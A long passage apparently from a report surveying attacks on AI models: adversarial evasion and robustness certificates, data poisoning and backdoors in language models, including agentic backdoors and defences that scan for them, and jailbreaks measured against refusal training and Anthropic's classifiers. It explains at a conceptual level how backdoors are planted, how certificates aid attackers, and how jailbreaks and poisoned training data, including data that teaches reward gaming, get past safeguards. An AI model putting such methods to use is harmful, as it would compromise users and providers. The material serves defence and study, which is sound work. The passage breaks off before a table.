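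Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust image classifiers published up to 2024 with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models all came from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On average, their accuracy on unaltered images was between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points lower than that of the ordinary models, depending on the test. About half of the comparisons used a similar architecture instead of the same one. With exact matches only, the range was 4 to 14 points.

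The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, correctly classified 93.6 per cent of unaltered images and 75.28 per cent of attacked ones. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 levels, which people barely notice. The best ordinary model correctly classified 99.5 per cent of unaltered images.

In Bunzel's averages for the same test, the robust models were right on 87.5 per cent of ordinary images and 53.4 per cent of attacked ones. Their accuracy on ordinary images was about 7.6 points lower than that of similar models. A rough calculation from these averages shows that, if an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about one image in eight is an attack. Few products face that many attacks, but overall accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and one successful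 attack may do far more harm than one ordinary mistake, so a provider has to weigh the two kinds of error separately.

Results on ImageNet, a harder test with 1,000 classes, are similar. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a classifier from 2024 that was right on 79.1 per cent of ordinary images and 53.1 per cent under AutoAttack, which could change each colour value by up to 4 levels. Measured accuracy also depends on the attack. Another classifier was right on 48.4 per cent of images under a single common attack, but 42.4 per cent under AutoAttack.

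Another drawback of adversarial training is robust overfitting, which Gipiškis and colleagues list as a risk source. After a certain point, more adversarial training makes the model less robust on unseen images, particularly once the developer reduces the size of the training steps. The model keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images, so a developer who looks only at those will not notice the decline. Developers usually guard against this by attacking a separate set of images during training and stopping when robustness on them peaks. Goodfellow and colleagues chose the length of their training in much this way.

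Training against one kind of change may not protect against another. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Accuracy was below random guessing when researchers counted the worst result across all the attacks. Published robustness claims have also been too optimistic. Researchers retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack and often found robustness more than 10 points below what the original papers had reported. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence, and cite one project that used them to defeat 13 published defences.

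### Robustness certificates

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change to a particular input within a stated limit will alter the model's answer. Exact verification methods can provide such guarantees for small networks but require too much computation for large ones. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved a method that works for networks of any size.

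Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and asks the model to classify them all. The most common answer becomes the final one. If the most common class has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, no change smaller than the radius R can alter the final answer, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the converted values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is about 0.64.

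The proof assumes the worst possible model consistent with those probabilities. When an attacker moves the input, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it but still overlaps heavily with the old cloud, so most copies fall where the model gave the original answer. In the example, a move of 0.64 in the worst direction reduces the probability of the original answer from 90 to 50 per cent, and any smaller move leaves it in the majority. Because the method estimates the probabilities from samples, the guarantee has a small, controllable chance of being wrong.

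The radius measures the total change as a straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. On a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 163 of 255 levels to a single value, about 5 levels to each of 1,000 values, or less than half a level to each of the 150,000 values in a photograph. The ImageNet attacks described above can change every value by 4 levels, a distance of about 6.1, so this certificate would not cover them.

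Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee that extends to the stated radius.

| Noise (σ) | Ordinary accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise can give a larger radius, but it also hides details that the model needs. The repeated classifications increase the computation needed for every answer.

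Gipiškis and colleagues label certificates as experimental and say that current methods certify only against changes to pixels within a certain distance. That description is slightly too narrow, because one of the two works they cite for this measure, by Lou and colleagues, certifies language models against certain changes to text. The experimental label still seems right, because certificates cover only small changes and substantially reduce accuracy.

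The catalogue also lists certificates as a risk source, because attackers can exploit them. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes one such attack. A certificate marks out a region that contains no successful attack, so an attacker can skip that region and search beyond it. Once the attacker finds an input that the model gets wrong, the certificate for the wrong answer shows how far that input can move back towards the original and still cause the error. In the paper's tests, this method produced the smallest changes 74 per cent more often than comparable attacks did, and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10 per cent.

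These attacks succeed outside the certified region, so they do not break the guarantee. But publishing the radius for each input helps attackers, and Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates highly confidential. A provider could still publish the certified accuracy over a whole test set, which reveals much less about any single input.

Certificates can also mislead users, because a certificate guarantees that nearby inputs get the same answer but not that the answer is correct. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) showed that large changes to images could produce wrong answers with "spoofed" certificates. A car could misread a defaced stop sign, for example, and the wrong reading could still have a valid certificate.

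### Models that take images and text

Much recent work on evasion concerns CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. Many vision-language models use its image encoder, the component that converts a picture into numbers. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) gives the example of LLaVA, which connects this encoder to a language model. A weakness in the encoder can therefore affect many products, but developers can replace it with a more robust encoder without retraining the rest of the model.

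*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) notes that adversarial training from scratch takes a great deal of computation for models as large as CLIP, so researchers usually fine-tune the encoder of a finished model on attacked images. The first such method paired each image with a fixed phrase containing its label. The 2026 paper uses richer descriptions to generate the attacks and reports a better balance between accuracy and robustness. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that earlier methods departed too far from CLIP's original training, and reports that staying closer to it preserves more accuracy on unaltered images and makes robustness carry over better to new tasks. Other defences adjust the text that accompanies the image or act only when the model is in use.

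*Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation, using an ordinary CLIP model to help make a CLIP model of a different design more robust. It reports gains in both robustness and performance on unaltered inputs across 15 datasets. If that result holds up against adaptive attacks, the trade-off between the two may be less severe for these models than for older classifiers.

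### General-purpose models and the missing limit

Adversarial training and certificates both require a defined set of permitted changes to the input. For images, researchers use the rule that no colour value may change by more than 8 levels, because such a change leaves the picture looking the same to a person and so does not alter the correct label. Withstanding these changes is a minimum requirement, since attackers can make larger ones.

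There is no obvious way to measure how much an alteration to text changes its meaning. "Refund order 4815" and "Refund order 4816" differ by one character but require different actions, while two requests for the same forbidden information may share no words. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which a picture of a forbidden word, drawn with typed characters, got a chatbot to give information that it withheld when the word was spelled normally. The two requests meant the same thing, but no reasonable limit on changed characters would have included both.

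Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that attacks on classifiers and language models differ in a basic way. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack on a classifier, because the correct label changes too. But a language model should never produce certain harmful outputs, whatever the input, so any message could be an attack. "Harmful" also has no formal definition that a training process could use as its loss. They conclude that there is little hope of principled defences for language models, and add that even the problem of small changes to images remains largely unsolved.

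According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a formal test would need to specify the possible inputs and outputs, the permitted attacks, the attacker's goals and the consequences of success. A provider can specify all of these for a narrow purpose, such as resisting misspellings. But the result then applies only to misspellings, and an attacker can rephrase the request instead.

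Adversarial training carries over to general-purpose AI in a weaker form. The catalogue's definition allows the adversarial inputs to come from experts, users or other AI systems, so developers can collect successful attacks and train on them, as they do against jailbreaks. But this training covers a sample of attacks instead of approximating the worst case in a defined set. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) also warns that generating attacks during training may not scale efficiently to models with trillions of parameters.

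The original methods are still useful for parts of a general-purpose system where the provider can define the permitted changes and the correct answer. Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot accepts photographs of damaged goods and decides whether the damage qualifies for a refund. The model's provider could use a more robust image encoder, and the shop could measure how often tiny pixel changes reverse a decision. Neither step would stop a customer from sending a photograph of someone else's torn sofa, so the shop would still need to check that the picture shows the sofa it sold.

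## Poisoning and backdoors: attacks on training

Poisoning takes place during a model's training, whereas an evasion attack targets a finished model. A poisoning attacker may finish long before anyone uses the model.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning either the training data or a ready-made model that others build on. A backdoor is only one possible result of poisoning, so a poisoned model does not necessarily have one.

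Vassilev and colleagues also divide poisoning by its effect. Availability poisoning makes a model worse at everything. One early attack filled spam with words from ordinary emails, so that the filter learned to block ordinary emails too. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers to a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance, while a backdoor changes its answer to any input that contains the trigger. (Planting false text in documents that a finished system looks up is a different attack, closer to prompt injection.)

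Standard accuracy tests usually reveal availability poisoning because it lowers the scores, but a backdoored model scores normally unless a test happens to include the trigger. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), which studies rewriting training data as a defence, similarly notes that safety benchmarks can expose a model that has become generally willing to help with malicious requests, but not a backdoored one.

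### Who could poison a model, and who could notice

General-purpose models learn in stages, and different people supply the data for each. In pre-training, a model learns from text collected mostly from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). No developer can read that much text, and anyone who can publish on a page the developer collects can add to the training data.

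Instruction tuning uses far less data. Gipiškis and colleagues note that an attacker therefore needs fewer bad examples, and that developers sometimes collect the data from anonymous volunteers. A customer may later fine-tune the model for its own purposes. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, from the research group FAR.AI, describes three ways this can go wrong. A malicious customer can fine-tune the safeguards away, an outsider can contaminate part of an honest customer's dataset, or an honest customer can choose its data carelessly.

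| Stage | Who could poison it | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Anyone whose text the developer collects | The developer or the publisher of the dataset |
| Instruction tuning | Crowd workers, contractors, volunteers | The developer, who can inspect a smaller dataset |
| Customer fine-tuning | The customer, its staff or its data suppliers | The customer, and the provider if it runs the fine-tuning |
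| Reuse of a downloaded model | Whoever trained, altered or hosts the model | The business that downloads it, usually without the training data |

In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) give an example of poisoning in customer fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two small language models on poisoned data to check security alerts. The models seemed to improve at the job, but they also learned to dismiss genuine alerts about one particular user. A company would probably notice this only if it tested alerts about that user, which it would have no special reason to do.

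### The 250-document study

Most earlier studies of pre-training poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

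The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. They trained each of the 24 resulting combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

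The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The effect was measured with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at the end of training for every size of model, but the attack failed with 100.

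The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest model read 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. The poisoned shares are

420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035 per cent

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016 per cent

Suppose a standard required developers to keep possible poison below 0.001 per cent of the training data. For the smallest model, that would allow 120,000 tokens, or about 71 documents, which is fewer than the 100 that failed. For the largest, it would allow 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,550 documents, which is six times the number that succeeded. The same threshold would therefore protect the smallest model but not the largest.

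Measuring poisoned data as a percentage also made large models look safer than they are. Earlier work often assumed the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the training data, which for the 13-billion-parameter model would be about 155,000 documents of this length. An attacker might well give up on writing that many, but a computer program could produce 250 in an afternoon.

Smaller experiments in the same study support the result. The researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of whether they made up 0.1 or 5 per cent of the data. In fine-tuning, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* suggests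 that model size itself increases the risk. Across 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily from poisoned fine-tuning data.

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* offers some contrary evidence. It describes a fine-tuning attack in which success seemed to depend on the share of poisoned data, because 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. The comparison isn't decisive, since 2,000 may have been enough in both cases. But it would still be premature for a standard to set a fixed limit of, say, 200 documents. Souly and colleagues tried only three quantities, so the true minimum could be anywhere between 100 and 250 and could differ somewhat between models.

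The study has other limits. Gibberish is easy to teach, and more complicated behaviours may need more examples. The largest model was small by current standards. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues also did not try to get documents into a real company's dataset, although they cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. Most importantly, they stopped before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so they could not tell whether the backdoors would have survived it.

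### Whether a backdoor survives later training

By 2024, researchers had shown that some backdoors survive safety training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American research programme on backdoors, summarises an earlier study in which researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data. Three of the four planted behaviours lasted through later training, all except a jailbreak backdoor.

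Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an agent run an attacker's command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1 per cent. With the other kind, the largest did so on only 10.5 per cent. This measure favours the attacker because it requires only one success in 32 attempts, but an agent that many people use all day may well encounter a trigger that many times.

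The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. At the largest model size, the average score after pre-training was 58.5 per cent with poison and 58.3 per cent without. A developer who checked only these scores would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

A share of 0.1 per cent was 100 million tokens here, about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. The attack still had some success when Hu and colleagues reduced the share to 0.0005 per cent, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in that experiment. So it seems that a harmful backdoor can survive when planted with a similarly small amount of text, but the models in which it worked reliably were trained on far more poison.

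Later training sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 examples of refusals (2 per cent) was enough for a success rate above 90 per cent. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, then deactivated the backdoor. Clean training afterwards is worthwhile, but a developer can't assume that it has worked, because a model with a dormant backdoor looks the same as a model without one until the trigger appears.

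### When clean data makes poison stronger

Developers often mix fine-tuning data from several sources. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data, although one would expect it to dilute the poison or, at worst, make no difference.

Their main experiment used a harmless trait, answering in German. A model instructed to use German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from the output of an identical model even when that output doesn't show them. When the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for other users without the instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy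 answered in German to 72 per cent of the prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others.

The explanation they propose is that, in the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always appear together. The model can't tell which of them goes with the trait, and training favours the task because it is the larger feature. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they rule the task out and leave the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model:

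L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

L is the share of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger, P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the resistance to learning from the task and from the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 76 per cent, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3 per cent. With only 100 poisoned examples, the closely matched clean data raises L to only 6 per cent. The researchers chose the constants themselves, so the formula illustrates the idea more than it tests it. It also does not explain why a large number of poisoned examples sometimes works without clean data.

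The effect also appeared in an image classifier. After fine-tuning on 500 poisoned pictures of digits, it misread 9.8 per cent of other digits when they carried the trigger. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of the poisoned digits to the training data raised this to 60.5 per cent. The effect was smaller for a harmful trait. In that test, the poisoned examples were answers that gamed the marking criteria for a task, each paired with an instruction to do so. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3 per cent for an untrained copy. When four-fifths of the training data was clean, the rate was 15.7 per cent if the clean data was similar to the poisoned examples, 9.7 per cent if it was general instruction data, and 6.0 per cent if it was maths problems.

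This is compatible with the finding of Souly and colleagues that clean data hardly matters. Their fine-tuning datasets always contained as many clean refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, so they probably already provided the contrast. The new experiments used only two small language models and mostly a light form of fine-tuning that trains a few added parameters. Nobody has yet tested the effect in pre-training or in larger models.

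Even so, the result weakens the safety check of testing each dataset separately. Suppose a developer buys data from two suppliers and fine-tunes a separate trial model on each batch. Both trial models could behave perfectly while a model trained on the two batches together has a backdoor, so the developer should also test the mixture. Inspecting the examples directly doesn't guarantee safety either, since *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that harmful training data can pass screening similar to what Anthropic uses in production.

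### Cleaning the data

Gipiškis and colleagues describe data cleaning as a series of filters, from simple rules that catch duplicates and badly formatted files to statistical searches for unusual examples. The simple rules need little computation and catch crude tampering. Statistical filters need more computation and also remove good data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, cleaning works better when poisoned data makes up a fairly large part of the dataset. This is a limitation because 250 poisoned documents can be a very small part of a dataset.

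Suppose that the largest model in that study was trained on 260 billion tokens from 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and that a filter catches 90 per cent of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags one clean document in 1,000. It would flag 225 poisoned documents and 260,000 clean ones. That is too many to read, but the developer could delete them all and lose only 0.1 per cent of the data. The 25 poisoned documents left would be well below the number that failed to work in the study. The filter would be valuable, at least until attackers responded by planting more poisoned documents.

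Real filters can do much worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 ordinary ones and tried to detect them with several anomaly detectors and a language model judge. Most versions of these filters found none of the poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means finding all the poison and flagging nothing else. The poisoned examples were well written and on topic, so anomaly detectors had little to find.

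Influence functions can help identify poisoned training examples by their effect on the model rather than their appearance. As *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains, they estimate how a model's output would change if a given example were added or removed, without retraining the model each time. Approximations have made this feasible for models with billions of parameters. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) used the method on models that summarise text. The top fifth of examples by influence contained 87 to 89 per cent of the poisoned examples, and the top tenth contained 71 to 73 per cent.

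That narrows the search a good deal in a fine-tuning dataset, where a second filter can then check the top fifth. In the web-scale dataset above, though, the top fifth would be 52 million documents. The developer also has to train a model on the suspect data before calculating influence. Backdoors may be missed, because the calculation measures influence on outputs the developer chose. If none of those outputs involve the trigger, the examples that planted the backdoor may not stand out.

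Some defences for classifiers have a mathematical guarantee. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote, so one poisoned example can change at most one vote. But 250 poisoned examples could change 250 votes, and each change can narrow the winner's lead by two. Guaranteeing the result against them would require a lead of more than 500 votes, and so more than 500 separately trained models, which no one is likely to train for a large language model.

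### Records, integrity checks and diagnosis

Provenance records show where each piece of data came from and who has handled it, but not whether it has been poisoned. They are mainly useful when a developer learns that a source was bad and wants to find everything it supplied. Keeping them takes staff time, and Gipiškis and colleagues warn that documentation often goes missing when organisations share data. For web text, the recorded source may be only an anonymous account.

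It is probably best to keep these records out of the training text, because a tag that marks everything from one supplier could act as a trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features like this before mixing sources, but they have not tested whether this works.

An integrity check compares a file with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that publishers of web datasets supply these codes, because some datasets are only lists of addresses, and someone else can take control of the content at an address. The check takes almost no effort and catches nearly any substitution made after the publisher computed the code, but it misses malicious content that was already there. It also rejects pages that have changed for innocent reasons, as web pages often do.

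When a business downloads a model, a matching hash proves that it has the file the publisher released, and a conventional security scan may find malicious code packed in with the model. Neither check tests what the model learned, and the hash will match even if the publisher planted a backdoor.

Poisoning diagnosis is a measure that uses symptoms to identify the likely attack. The provider compares the symptoms with known attacks, taking into account the type of model, the type of data and the extent of the damage, and then applies the known defences against the most likely attack. This is useful after an incident and mainly requires expertise and preparation. But a new kind of attack may not match any known one, and a dormant backdoor has no symptoms. With web-scale training data, even a correct diagnosis might leave the developer with millions of documents to search.

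### Searching a finished model for backdoors

A business that downloads a model has no training data to clean, so it can only examine the model. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test how well this works. They assumed that the defender could see the parameters and knew which behaviour to worry about, but did not know whether a trigger existed or what it was.

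The best method was simply to try a long list of candidate triggers and rank them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. It identified the real trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but it could only do this because the researchers had put that trigger on the list, along with about 24,000 random tokens. Testing each candidate on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers, and if the trigger could be any pair of those tokens, there would be 576 million candidates. More sophisticated searches, which used the model's gradients, found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the trigger. Some poisoned models were unusually easy to jailbreak, which could itself be a sign to defenders that something is wrong.

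Another scanner prompts a model to reproduce poisoned examples that it has memorised, so it does not need a list. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none. The approach also depends on the model reproducing the poisoned examples. When *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the basic idea on a different backdoor, only one of 512 generated texts was related to that backdoor.

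Adaptive attackers are a problem here, as they are with evasion. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors by analysing the parameters of small models without running them. When the attacker knew about the method and trained the model to evade it, the method succeeded in 0 of 16 cases.

Customers who can access a model only through its provider's service can't use backdoor detection methods that need the model's parameters. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method available to them, in which a model's answers are fed back to it as new prompts to see whether a trigger appears. Detection rates on six models ranged from 0 to 7 per cent.

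Catching a backdoor as it activates may be easier than finding its trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work in which a simple detector used the internal activity of models that researchers had deliberately backdoored to predict almost perfectly when they would misbehave. This method also requires access to the model's internals, and it may not work as well on backdoors that an attacker has designed to avoid detection.

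Vassilev and colleagues therefore advise treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the product to limit the damage it can do. The furniture shop cannot tell whether someone poisoned its chatbot's model years ago, but an identity check in ordinary software and a cap on refunds would restrict both a backdoored chatbot and one that a customer had tricked.

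## Jailbreaking: getting a model to do what its provider forbids

Jailbreaking gets a finished model to do what its provider trained or configured it to refuse, and requires no access to the model's training. Gipiškis and colleagues define the term slightly more broadly, as an adversarial input that makes a model's behaviour deviate from its intended use. Some jailbreaks come from programs that use the model's parameters to search for an input that works. Others rely on role-play or argument in ordinary sentences that anyone can write.

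A universal jailbreak is a method that works on nearly every forbidden question in a subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) also require it to work reliably and to produce detailed, specific answers. They worry most about universal jailbreaks because a beginner trying to make a chemical or biological weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. If a project needed 20 correct answers and a jailbreak produced each with a probability of 90 per cent, the chance of getting all 20 right would be about 12 per cent.

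### Whether jailbreaking is a kind of evasion

Jailbreaking loosely fits the definition of evasion, because the correct response to a forbidden request is a refusal and the attacker's wording gets the model to respond differently. But it does not fit the European draft standard's definition of an adversarial example, which requires a small change to a normal input. A jailbreak can be thousands of words long and look nothing like what a customer would normally write. It also does not need to be hidden, because there is usually nobody else in the conversation to notice it.

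Evasion in the strict sense does occur when a jailbreak gets past a provider's separate filter by causing it to classify harmful text as harmless. An attack on a chatbot with such a filter therefore often has two parts, one that gets past the filter and one that overcomes the model's own refusal.

### Who is harmed when the user is the attacker

A jailbreaker gets the answer they asked for and has no reason to report it, whereas the customer harmed by the furniture shop's refund thief could complain. Any harm from a jailbreak usually comes later and falls on someone else, such as the people a weapon injures, though it can also fall on a user who follows dangerous medical advice. Some jailbreaks harm nobody, as when a novelist obtains a gruesome scene that a cautious provider had forbidden. Providers therefore seldom hear about jailbreaks from victims, and a count of successful jailbreaks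 is a poor measure of harm.

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity and is working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It gives a jailbreak four scores:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of task it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily someone could obtain it

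The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, which assessors may raise but not lower. If the first score is 0, the level is 0 whatever the others are. Log4Shell, for example, is a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it then, before any other tool could, would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

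Measuring the gain over existing tools makes sense for a single jailbreak. But if several companies' models can be jailbroken to do the same dangerous task, each company can cite the others' models and give its own jailbreak a low score.

### Why safety training leaves gaps

The catalogue's classes of jailbreak include attacks through images, attacks in unusual text encodings or in languages with little written text, attacks that fill a long input with examples, and attacks that transfer from open models to closed ones. The first two work for much the same reason. A model gets most of its abilities from pre-training on an enormous range of text and images, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it can understand a request in a form in which it has rarely or never seen a refusal. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that safety training may include little or no text in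 rarer encodings, and that a model is usually less robust to some kinds of input than to others, so an attacker can choose the weakest.

Long inputs are also a problem because models can learn a task from examples in a prompt, without any change to their parameters. This ability is a large part of what makes them useful. A few examples of forbidden behaviour may have no effect while a great many do, so the weakness grows as providers let their models accept longer inputs. Researchers do not fully understand how this learning works, so it is hard to guarantee that a model will not relearn something it was trained to refuse.

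Greater capability alone does not seem to make models resistant to jailbreaks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads a team that attacks models at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that scores on capability tests explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes improvements in resistance to engineering work on safeguards.

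### Refusal training

In refusal training, a provider collects requests that the model should decline, pairs them with refusals and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. The provider can also add successful jailbreaks to the data, which is the weaker form of adversarial training that is possible with language models. The method adds almost no computation to each answer. Its drawback is that the attacker is trying to mislead the same model that has to decide whether to refuse.

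Refusal training alone once gave little protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the work of Sharma and colleagues, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked only 14 per cent of jailbreak prompts when it had no other safeguard. The researchers had generated 10,000 prompts, including many of the most effective attacks then known. Newer models do better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in autumn 2026, refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' figures are not comparable because they used different tests, but the failure rate in OpenAI's test fell nearly fivefold.

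A failure rate of 8.5 per cent is still high if an attacker can keep trying. An attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the failures probably cluster around particular techniques, which is worse for the provider because an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly.

### Classifiers that read the conversation

Many providers add classifiers, separate and usually smaller models that check the main model's inputs and outputs. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic train theirs from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The chemistry rules, for example, allow explanations of high-school material and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example conversations for each rule, and the developers translate and reword them and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks.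 One classifier reads the user's input, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. When a new danger appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new training data.

They first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering rewards of up to $15,000. The attackers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 183 who took an active part spent more than 3,000 hours in total over two months. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical.

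An improved version refused fewer requests than the earlier one. On the 10,000 generated jailbreaks, it reduced the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7 per cent. The increase in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

Anthropic then put a guarded model online for a week in February 2025 and invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier to beat than a real product because an automatic grader told attackers whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic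 left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, the earlier result should be read with caution. More than 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak was good evidence that one was hard to find, but the public found one with a similar amount of work.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that the main weakness of the earlier system was that each classifier checked only part of the conversation. Attackers could write requests that looked harmless until the model started to answer them, or get answers that looked harmless without the request. Such tricks usually make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, one reduced the model's accuracy from 74 to 32 per cent and another reduced it to 49 per cent. The difference suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

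The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that assesses the request and answer together. To save computation, they put a probe in front of it. The probe is a simple calculation on the numbers that the main model produces internally as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. It screens every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent to the classifier. For those, a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores determines whether the system blocks the answer.

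The table compares four designs. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

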